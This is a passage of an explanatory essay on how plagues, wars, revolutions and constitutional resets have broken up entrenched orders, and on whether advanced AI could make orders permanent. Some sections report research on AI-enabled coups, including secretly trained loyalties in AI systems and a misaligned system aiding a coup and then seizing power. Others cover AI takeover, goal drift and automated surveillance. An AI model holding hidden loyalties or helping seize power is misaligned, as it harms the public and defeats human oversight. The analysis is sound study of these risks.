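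Wars, coups and other crises end many constitutions, but Elkins and two other political scientists found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, if more groups took part in writing them, and if they are more detailed. An easily amended constitution can adapt to new conditions, so people have less reason to replace it. Groups that helped to write one are more likely to defend it. The benefit of detail is more surprising, since a detailed text should go out of date faster. Elkins and his colleagues suggest that groups which have bargained over the details have invested more in the result and have a stronger reason to keep it up to date.

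These are statistical associations, and countries that manage to write an inclusive constitution may already be more stable than others. Replacing a constitution also does not guarantee a reset. The Dominican Republic has had more than thirty constitutions, several of which helped a president stay in power.

### Who can enforce a reset, and who can stop it?

A planned reset takes something from people who would rather keep it, so someone must be able to make them give it up. Ammisaduqa had judges, officials and the death penalty to enforce his. An American court can treat an expired law as no longer in force, which is one reason sunset clauses are easier to enforce than a return of land. Some people think AI systems could one day enforce planned resets.

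The reset must also be able to begin when the people in office oppose it, and American legislatures and courts have sometimes blocked constitutional conventions. Oklahoma's constitution requires a vote on whether to hold a convention at least every 20 years, but the state has not held such a vote since 1970. Maryland voters approved a convention in 1950 by more than three to one, but the legislature never called it. In Hawaii in 1996, slightly more people voted yes than no, but the state's Supreme Court ruled that blank ballots counted against the proposal.

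Florida has come closest to solving this problem. Every 20 years, a commission meets automatically and can send constitutional amendments to the voters without the legislature's approval. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978, accepted eight of nine in 1998, and all seven that reached them in 2018. However, the governor, the leaders of the two legislative chambers and the chief justice choose nearly all of the commission's members.

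The Babylonian kings had the opposite weakness. They could force creditors to obey, but they also decided when to act and which debts to cancel, and no decree threatened the king's own position.

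## Which of these mechanisms would advanced AI weaken, preserve or create?

Most historical resets worked because elites needed other people. Landlords needed tenants, governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, and rulers needed obedient guards. If advanced AI did this work instead, plagues, mass wars and revolutions would probably lose most of their power to reduce inequality or remove an elite. Rival states could still overturn an entrenched order. AI could also cause new shocks, such as coups that need almost no accomplices.

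| Mechanism | What it depended on | What advanced AI could change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague | Employers with no substitute for dead workers | Machines replace the dead | Leveling mostly disappears |
| Mass-mobilization war | Governments that needed millions of soldiers and workers | Machines fight and make the weapons | Bargaining power disappears, destruction remains |
| Revolution | Troops who refused to shoot | Automated forces obey whoever controls them | Much weaker |
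| State collapse | Institutions that nobody could rebuild | Copies of records and AI officials in many places | Weaker, unless all copies fail together |
| Conquest and foreign influence | Rival states | One power might dominate, or defense might become much easier | Preserved while rivals exist |
| Death of rulers | Aging | Medicine or digital minds could end it | Slightly weaker, or much weaker if guards are automated too |
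| Redistribution by law | Rulers or voters willing to act against owners | Owners can move capital abroad faster | Still possible, but with less pressure behind it |
| New technology | Inventions that favored new groups | Invention speeds up, then perhaps runs out | Stronger at first |
| Coup | Many willing accomplices | A few people could command loyal machines | Stronger |

### What would make an order permanent?

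In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could end this kind of instability. They list four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, technological or social changes that favored new values, and rebellion. They argue that a sufficiently powerful institution could use AI to remove all four, but they don't claim that any institution will.

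William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes one way a government that dominates the world could use AI to make its constitution last forever. The government trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, gives that system authority over an automated army and police force, and stores copies of it in many places. If people disagree about what the constitution means, or suspect that a later system has changed, officials can start an unchanged copy of the original and ask it. It would be as if American courts could ask James Madison about each new case instead of guessing what he would have thought.

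The plan requires alignment, which means that AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for advanced AI. Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve the problem with enough time, partly because a dominant government would face an easier version of it than competing companies do. Such a government could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could test copies of its systems in many simulated crises. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think rule by AI systems outside human control is more likely than a return to ordinary politics with mutinies and palace coups.

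The plan also requires a dominant power or a substitute for one, because otherwise an order could still lose a war. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one country or alliance will dominate in the decades after advanced AI arrives, and he suggests two possible substitutes. Rival countries could sign a treaty and build their armies from AI systems that enforce it, provided that each side can inspect the other's systems. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks such an advantage could last if no major technologies were left to invent.

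Even well-aligned AI systems might slowly change their goals as they learn about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often and having unchanged copies supervise them, but they can't rule out every source of drift. That uncertainty matters most for their claim that an institution could last for millions of years, but an order that survived every shock for just five hundred years would already be very different from most in the historical record.

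A government might also become permanent in steps. If its leaders can secure their power for 10 years, they may use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the leaders' chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 35 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero after that. But if the risk halves at each stage, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81 percent.

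Elites have long used their power to try to keep it. Italian landowners, for example, entailed their estates to protect them from the next plague. But they could not keep reducing the risk to their position, because they still depended on tenants, heirs and soldiers.

### Would a plague still raise wages?

In the land-labor model, losing half of 100 workers raised the wage from 10 bushels to 14.1 and cut rents by 29 percent. If employers could rent a machine that does one worker's job for 10.5 bushels, they wouldn't pay a person more than that, so the wage would stop rising at 10.5. They would replace about 41 of the 50 dead workers with machines, and rents would fall by only about 5 percent.

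A plague affects wages less when machines are cheaper. If machines already cost less than workers before the plague, the number of survivors doesn't affect wages.

Without scarce labor, it is unclear what would limit large fortunes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labor have needed each other for most of history. A third hammer adds little if the worker has only two hands. So when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Trammell and Patel therefore think Piketty was wrong that capital accumulation by itself drove up inequality in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a good substitute for labor, at least in the United States.

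Robots that can do all the work could also use any extra tools, so the return on capital would no longer fall as it accumulated, and almost all income would go to its owners. Richer families also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors can't buy shares in most private companies. If one family starts with 100 times as much capital as another, and its fortune grows by 12 percent a year while the other's grows by 10 percent, it will have about 246 times as much after 50 years.

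Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Wars and wasteful heirs have broken up fortunes before. Trammell and Patel warn that these "clock-resetting shocks" could disappear if AI makes the world more stable or lets people control how their descendants use an inheritance.

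Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that capital's share of income could rise a lot without getting close to 100 percent. For labor's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires investment to stay profitable no matter how much capital already exists. Scarce land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because it makes equipment obsolete. If a machine loses 40 percent of its value every year, it must earn more than 40 percent of its value that year for its owner to profit.

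This objection matters most for the transition. If capital's share rose from 40 to 70 percent, workers would still earn 30 percent of all income, and a strike or labor shortage could hurt employers. Workers would lose most of that leverage once machines could do nearly all jobs as cheaply, even if many people were still employed.

TheZvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave key assumptions unstated. A very important one here is that today's owners will keep their property. Japan's landlords were secure until a government that didn't need them forced them to sell their land. If AI systems enforce property rights, the richest families will depend on whoever controls those systems.

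### Would governments still need their people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their people largely because they depend on them, in peace as well as in war. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its citizens and help them prosper. It also relies on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. If AI systems produced most of the wealth and did most of the state's work, these pressures would weaken even if elections continued. Nobody would have to plan this, since a country that kept people in these jobs could fall behind a rival that replaced them.

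Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families and pay less attention to everyone else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries.

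The comparison also gives some reason for hope. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it has shared the proceeds widely. Strong institutions can apparently survive sudden wealth if they are already in place. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work as police officers, soldiers and civil servants, which it would not need with advanced AI.

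Governments could still redistribute wealth by law, and Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in some ways as long as democracy lasts. High taxes would no longer discourage work, because little would depend on it, and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The main difficulty with taxing capital is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. He leaves his existing capital in place but invests all his profits in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, he will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about ten years. If it earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. East Asia's landlords couldn't take their rice fields abroad, but the owner of a robot factory could build the next one almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore think a heavy tax on capital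 would need international agreement. Albrecht adds that such a tax would hurt workers as long as production still requires both workers and machines, since each worker would have less equipment.

### Would automated troops refuse to shoot?

Revolutions often succeed when soldiers stop protecting the government. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to suppress demonstrations joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days.

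Suppose a ruler orders ten regiments to fire on a crowd, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 89 percent, and one mutiny can start more. If he instead uses ten robot units that run the same AI system, each with the same chance of refusing, they will probably all respond in the same way. The chance of any refusal is then only about 20 percent, but a refusal would leave him with no army.

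Automation could preserve this check on rulers if designers built military AI to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Davidson and colleagues expect this to be difficult because heads of state will want systems that obey them, people may not trust a machine to judge which orders are lawful, and a military crisis could rush the decision.

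Rebels could also try to defeat the government's forces instead of winning them over. But Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it spread. Such a state might be able to afford to watch everyone. In 2022, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost 87,600 dollars a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and another fall of that size would cut the annual cost to roughly 300 to 15,000 dollars. These figures assume software as capable as a human guard, and estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough.

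Trammell and Patel suggest that even if nobody needed ordinary people's work, they might be able to do enough damage that elites had to give them a say. AI could spread this ability, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. Trammell and Patel hope that society could find an arrangement in which people have enough of this power to be taken seriously but not enough to wreck the world. That seems a fragile basis for democracy, because even a good government would have strong reasons to keep such weapons away from its citizens.

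People might also revolt before anyone has an automated army. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that expectations alone can cause upheaval, as when a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. By the same logic, workers and soldiers who expected machines to replace them might revolt while their cooperation still mattered. The most dangerous time for an entrenched order could then be shortly before full automation. An early revolt might fail, though, and a frightened government might automate its forces faster in response.

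### How much does it matter that rulers die?

A ruler's death usually changes less than one might expect. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases.

The researcher Anders Sandberg, interviewed about life extension by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, has estimated how long dictators would rule if they didn't age. He used data on political leaders to model how the chance of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of aging. The average dictator ruled only about four years longer than the normal average of around 12 years. Relatively few dictators die peacefully in office, and many lose power to the ambitious people around them.

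Succession can still matter a lot in some cases. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Mao's death in 1976, for example, opened the way for market reforms. A few dictators could also rule for centuries even if the average one would not.

A more basic problem is that Sandberg's data come from a world in which every dictator depends on human generals and guards. Suppose a ruler has an 8 percent chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2 percent chance of dying. He rules for 10 years on average. If he stopped aging and could no longer die, the average would rise to only 12.5 years. If he remained mortal but perfectly loyal AI guards protected him from rivals, it would rise to 50. With both changes, nothing in this example would remove him. Ending aging would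 extend his rule only a little by itself, but it could extend it enormously once AI had removed the threat from rivals.

Even without a dictator, longer lives could also entrench an elite. MacAskill notes that values have often changed as one generation replaced another, which would happen less if the same people held power for centuries or could design successors who shared their views. Fortunes would last longer too, since people who never die don't divide their estates among heirs.

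### Could a state still collapse beyond repair?

When the Mycenaean palaces burned, Greece lost the administration that ran them and eventually writing. A state run by AI could keep copies of its records and administrative systems in hundreds of places, so it could lose a capital or a province and still have those needed to collect taxes.

Finnveden and colleagues think it could survive most natural disasters too. They cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an irreversible collapse this century. The largest volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts threaten civilization mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail. Machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could keep working through several dark years.

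But copies offer little protection if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose a government has five backup centers, each with a 10 percent chance of failing independently. The chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. If they all run the same software, and it has a 1 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all five rises to about 1 in 100. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether a dominant institution could defend itself against hacking, since an attack could do worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a decentralized one.

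If the AI systems running a society's farms, power stations and hospitals failed, inequality might fall, as it did in Britain when Roman rule ended. But ordinary people would probably fare much worse than they did then. Most people in Roman Britain lived off the land and could keep farming without the state. People who relied on AI would lose the same systems as the rich and have fewer reserves.

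### Would faster change keep unsettling the order?

New technology has upset social orders that seemed secure, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Advanced AI could make such changes far more frequent. If AI systems could think and do research much faster than people, decades of inventions and power struggles might happen in a few years.

Finnveden and colleagues accept this but think it would give leaders a strong reason to stabilize society. Anyone who expected a century's worth of wars and coups in the next few years would want protection just to survive. Once a government had paid for surveillance and automated enforcement, making them last might cost little more. MacAskill adds that society could eventually invent nearly everything it can, after which new technology would no longer help new groups rise.

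Leaders have often wanted stability and failed to get it, so a strong motive isn't enough. The argument works only if somebody gains control during the upheaval. If several countries or companies kept pace with one another, rapid change might go on overturning social orders for a long time. It is also unclear how soon invention would run out, even with AI. Still, the most unstable period could have the most lasting consequences, because whoever gained control then might be very hard to remove.

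### What new resets could AI cause?

The most direct new threat to an existing elite is a coup by a very small group. Today, even a dictator needs officers, officials and workers who cooperate. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could acquire military robots that obey him even when his orders break the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and to build the same loyalty into later systems, until those controlled an army. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack the state's weapons or design better ones. The plotters might not need to control the whole military, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other units stayed out.

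A smaller plot is also easier to hide. If each accomplice has a 5 percent chance of betraying the plan, a coup that needs 20 accomplices has a 36 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs two has a 90 percent chance.

Reliable alignment would not remove this danger, because a perfectly aligned system could be loyal to one person. A misaligned system might help with a coup and later take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues judged in April 2025 that hiding such a loyalty in a prominent AI system would still be very difficult. They think independent audits, wider access to the best systems and military AI from several suppliers could make the risk very low, if work on them starts early enough.

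A coup like this would replace the people at the top and might change who owns what, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce inequality. Revolutionary leaders have usually had to reward at least some of their followers, whereas a ruler with a fully automated state could replace even his closest allies instead of rewarding them.

Power could also move to a new elite without a coup. Families whose wealth is in ordinary houses or farmland might fall far behind the owners of AI companies, even if they kept all their property. Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 percent of world income goes to owners of natural resources. They expect the largest gains to go to investors in private companies, which now hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000. A new elite would replace the old one while inequality rose, much as when a conquest enriches the winners.

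The same could happen between countries. Trammell and Patel think the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. Poorer countries would find it harder to catch up, because they have done so mainly by combining foreign machines and know-how with their own underused labor. A country that fell far enough behind might be unable to defend its old order, whatever its people wanted.

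An engineered pandemic could kill many members of an elite. But machines could keep the factories running, so surviving workers would gain little from the labour shortage, unlike those who survived the Black Death. The pandemic might even strengthen the existing order. MacAskill lists easily available bioweapons among the dangers that could lead rulers to adopt widespread surveillance, which would also help them stay in power.

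An AI takeover would be the most complete reset, because every human elite would lose power at once. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a similar result, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back, without any AI system rebelling. In both cases the rich might lose everything without the poor gaining anything, and people would probably have no way to bring about another reset.

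### How do things stand in late 2026?

Neither of the main conditions for a permanent order exists yet. No country dominates the world, and researchers can't guarantee that advanced AI systems will do what their makers intend. People still run every country's army, police force and ministries, so soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20, 2026, that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

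Even if both countries kept to such a rule, it might not preserve the power that soldiers have had in past revolutions. One general approving the targets for 10,000 armed drones would count as human involvement, and a ruler who wanted to crush an uprising would then need to persuade only that general.

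## Would the end of violent resets be a loss?

The end of violent resets would be a loss for people living under a bad order that they could not change any other way. For people living under a good order, it would mostly be a gain, because violence has destroyed good orders as well as bad ones. Much therefore depends on which order lasts and whether people can still change it peacefully. AI might protect peaceful change, for example by enforcing expiry dates on laws, but the people in power would have a strong interest in how those rules worked.

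### Why might it be a loss?

Past social orders allowed practices that most people now consider terrible wrongs, and the people who benefited were often the last to object. In 1800, slavery or serfdom was legal in much of the world. Slaveholders in the American South gave up slavery only after losing a war. If AI had made the social orders of 1800 permanent, millions of people might still be property. Today's societies probably have comparable wrongs, and the people who benefit from them may be just as slow to notice.

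A permanent order might also be badly wrong and leave nobody able to notice. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill suggests that moral progress may need new generations, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. If rulers could choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of children, a dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens or fear revolt, because it would have made them loyal from the start.

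In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), which considers the worst case, Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants. If he is right, a totalitarian ruler would not necessarily become gentler once AI had made his position secure. Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge both fell to foreign armies, and nobody knows how long they would have lasted otherwise.

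Caplan put the chance at 5 percent that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. When he quoted the estimate on Econlib (2008), he admitted that it involved a lot of guesswork, and he made it long before today's AI. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, treats the problem as somewhat less pressing than its top priorities because several unlikely things would have to happen, including a regime coming to dominate much of the world and then making its dominance last.

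### Does the threat of revolt restrain rulers?

The threat of revolt can protect people even if they never revolt, and a historian who counted only actual revolts would miss this benefit. Suppose a ruler could take an extra 10 million dollars a year from his subjects, but doing so would raise the yearly chance of a revolt by 5 percentage points, and a revolt would cost him 400 million. The expected cost is 20 million a year, so he leaves the money alone. If automated guards cut the added risk to 1 point, the expected cost falls to 4 million and he takes the money.

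One commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher*, a forum post about who would benefit from advanced AI, calls the possibility of revolutions or coups "an important sanity check on political systems." In the post's scenario, 10,000 people own all the automated labor, trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The commenter doubts that this is inevitable and thinks democracy could stay stable even if human labor were worth nothing. On this view, losing the threat of revolt is dangerous mainly if formal checks, such as laws and chains of command, don't replace the informal check that comes from needing many people's cooperation.

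The threat of overthrow has often been weak. The economist Ludwig von Mises argued that even dictators must follow public opinion, or the majority will overthrow them. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, offers Stalin as a counterexample. Most Soviet citizens were farmers and hated collectivization, yet by 1933 Stalin had almost eliminated private farming, killing millions of people in the process.

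Caplan's explanation is that people can want a revolution without being willing to fight for one. Suppose a new government would be worth 1,000 days' wages to a farmer, and joining a revolt would raise its chance of success by one in a million. His expected gain from joining is a thousandth of a day's wages, so even a small risk of prison should keep him at home.

Rulers sometimes back down. Lenin's government seized grain until many peasants starved, but he changed course in 1921, when his regime was close to collapse. A coup also needs far fewer people than a revolution, so a ruler may fear his own guards more than the public, though this fear protects the public only if the guards care what happens to ordinary people.

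### Why might people be better off without resets?

Violent resets have killed enormous numbers of people, and the dead gained nothing from any leveling that followed. Some of the deaths that Caplan counts are also evidence against violent resets, because the Soviet and Chinese governments came to power through revolution and civil war. Without violent resets, Stalin would never have ruled Russia, though the tsars might have stayed in power.

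The gains from violent resets were often brief, as in Prato after the Black Death. Violence also didn't fall only on bad social orders. For example, Poland's neighbors conquered it just as it was becoming more liberal.

Caplan fears permanent tyranny, but he doesn't recommend upheaval as the cure. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated." He writes that many countries that did nothing in particular about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it ended up with famine.

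Modern weapons add a reason to want resets to end, because the next one might leave nobody to rebuild. When Caplan reviewed a long list of global catastrophes for Econlib, nuclear war was the only one that gave him pause. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum discussion, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a possible biological weapon that could kill billions in a single malicious use. If each violent reset had a 5 percent chance of ending civilization, a society would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten of them.

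Bostrom argues that global governance and comprehensive surveillance would protect against many such dangers. Caplan worries that uniting the world to prevent catastrophe could lead to another catastrophe, permanent tyranny. The same measures that could prevent a shock from ending civilization could also prevent a revolt from ending a dictatorship.

### How much does the starting point matter?

A simple model shows what stability does. It is only an illustration, and none of its numbers are estimates. Suppose a society is always either good or bad. Each year, a bad society has a chance *a* of becoming good, and a good one has a chance *b* of becoming bad. After *t* years:

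Chance of being good = *g* + (*s* − *g*) × (1 − *a* − *b*)^*t*, with *g* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *s* is 1 if the society began good and 0 if it began bad, and *g* is the share of time it spends in the good state in the very long run. After 1,000 years, the results are:

| Yearly chance, bad to good | Yearly chance, good to bad | Chance of being good if it began bad | Chance of being good if it began good |
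|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 99% |

If a bad society has a 1 percent chance each year of becoming good, and a good one has the same chance of becoming bad, the starting point hardly matters after a few centuries. If AI cuts both chances a hundredfold, the starting point largely determines the outcome even a thousand years later, when a society that began good has a 91 percent chance of being good and one that began bad has only a 9 percent chance.

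The third row is the most worrying. In this case, bad orders use AI to protect themselves, while good ones stay as fragile as before, perhaps because they refuse to use the same methods. Nearly every good society eventually turns bad and stays that way. Karnofsky similarly argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* that open societies get many chances to lock themselves in, while even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent.

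The fourth row is the best outcome, where good orders are secure and bad ones can still change. But the technology alone won't produce it, because surveillance and loyal robots would protect a tyrant as well as a democracy.

In the model, whether stability is a good bet depends on the starting state. Over 1,000 years, a society with both chances at 0.01 percent spends an average of about 47 years in the good state if it began bad, and about 953 if it began good. If the two starts are equally likely, the average is 500 years, the same as for the changeable society, but the outcome is much less certain.

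This leaves out the harm done by change itself. The changeable society switches about ten times in 1,000 years. If each switch does as much harm as losing 20 good years, stability is the better bet whenever the chance of a good start is above about 27 percent, rather than 50 percent. If people could switch peacefully with almost no harm, the threshold would go back up to 50 percent. So the case for ending violent resets is much stronger than the case for ending change.

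### Can an order stay open only to certain kinds of change?

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a middle position, in which an institution could be changed only through a few endorsed processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Voters could rewrite its rules, but a general, a hacker or an AI system whose goals had drifted could not. Finnveden and colleagues think this is plausibly good, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming permanent. People who disagree about the future might also accept such an arrangement, because they would only have to agree on a way of making decisions.

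Voting could remove most of the harm from changing a social order, but it would not ensure that the changes were for the better. It also requires a decision about who can vote. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) expects almost all future beings to be digital. If each had a vote, they would soon have nearly all the votes, but if none did, a human minority would rule a majority with no say. If digital beings could vote, a company could also win elections without persuading anyone, by creating a million AI voters who shared its opinions.

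Moral reflection is harder to protect because it can look like a malfunction. To keep AI systems loyal, an institution might constantly test them and modify any that doubted its founding principles. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that methods that prevent accidental drift can also block changes that come from learning and reflection. In the extreme case, an institution could halt moral philosophy by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values. If the founders of a slaveholding society had built such a system, it might have treated the first abolitionist as a malfunction to correct.

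Voters could also decide to end voting. If there were a 0.1 percent chance each year that they would end it permanently, the chance of this happening within 1,000 years would be about 63 percent. Making the right to vote impossible to repeal would protect against this, but it would also lock in at least one rule. Karnofsky likewise thinks a free and changing world might need deliberate measures to preserve it, including some that enforce diversity and even randomness.

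### Could AI enforce expiry dates and limits on wealth?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a set time, for example 20 years, unless people reauthorize them. He thinks this is most useful for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights AI systems should have, who may use resources in space, and how to govern a national or international project to build advanced AI.

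His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. If AI packed a century of inventions and political change into each year, a 20-year law would last through 2,000 years' worth of change, but a limit on computation would end it much sooner. Such a limit would be easier to manipulate than a fixed date, though, because anyone with enough computers could make the law expire early.

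Other rules could be written to take effect only when they become necessary. Forethought's examples include limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept such limits more easily before they have anything to lose from them.

AI could make scheduled votes much harder to avoid. If an AI system ran elections and held each required vote on its due date, legislators could no longer skip one the way Oklahoma's have. Automated police could also stop enforcing a law the moment it expired.

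A limit on wealth would be harder to enforce. Suppose the law capped each person's wealth at 1,000 times the median, and an AI system moved any excess into a public fund. Owners could divide their property among relatives or put it in foundations they controlled. AI might trace most of these arrangements, but people can also hold power without owning much, as Soviet officials did, so the law would also have to limit control of AI systems.

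*The benevolence of the butcher* proposes giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key that AI systems would require before obeying an order. If an order needed 90 percent of the pieces, any group with slightly more than a tenth of them could block a tyrant, but also a reform that nearly everyone wanted. The post offers no solution to this problem and suggests the scheme would probably work only within a single country.

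People might also agree to share wealth before they know who will have it. Suppose two rivals each have a 50 percent chance of ending up with nearly everything, and each promises to give the other 20 percent if he wins. Both might prefer this to risking total loss, but the winner would have a strong reason to break his promise. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that contracts over future income are typically unenforceable under common law. Some of these deals would therefore have to rely on AI systems to arbitrate and enforce them.

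### Who would write the rules, and who could capture them?

The people who control the most advanced AI would be in the best position to write the rules. MacAskill warns that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could turn into something like a world government. The obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say over the AI's constitution and any changes to it. That board could require everyone else's powers to expire and exempt its own.

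Other countries may have the most influence before that happens. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or nearly essential parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and their factories and equipment would take a long time to replace. MacAskill thinks this would give them substantial bargaining power early on. They could ask for expiry dates in return for cooperation, much as soldiers and workers won concessions when governments needed them. Once the leading country could make its own chips, it would have less reason to agree.

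The people a fair rule was meant to limit could still gain control of it. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill concedes that groups might spend huge amounts competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. If a law earns a company 100 billion dollars a year, renewing it for 20 years is worth up to 2 trillion. A five-year renewal is worth 500 billion, but the company would have to win four times as often. Shorter terms give opponents more chances to win, but they don't reduce the total at stake.

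As with American sunset laws, an expiry date threatens incumbents only if people can live without whatever expires, and few could live without a power grid. Forethought recommends giving citizens wide access to very capable AI advisers, but incumbents who controlled those advisers could also use them to influence the vote.

A system that could force the world's most powerful people to give up power would itself be very powerful. In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan called movement toward world government the great political danger, because totalitarian states with freer rivals must either expose their future leaders to outside ideas or risk falling behind. Several independent powers would also spread the risk. If ten permanent orders each had an independent 50 percent chance of being bad, the chance that all ten were bad would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single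 world order. But ten powers could also fight one another with the weapons that make a final catastrophe possible.
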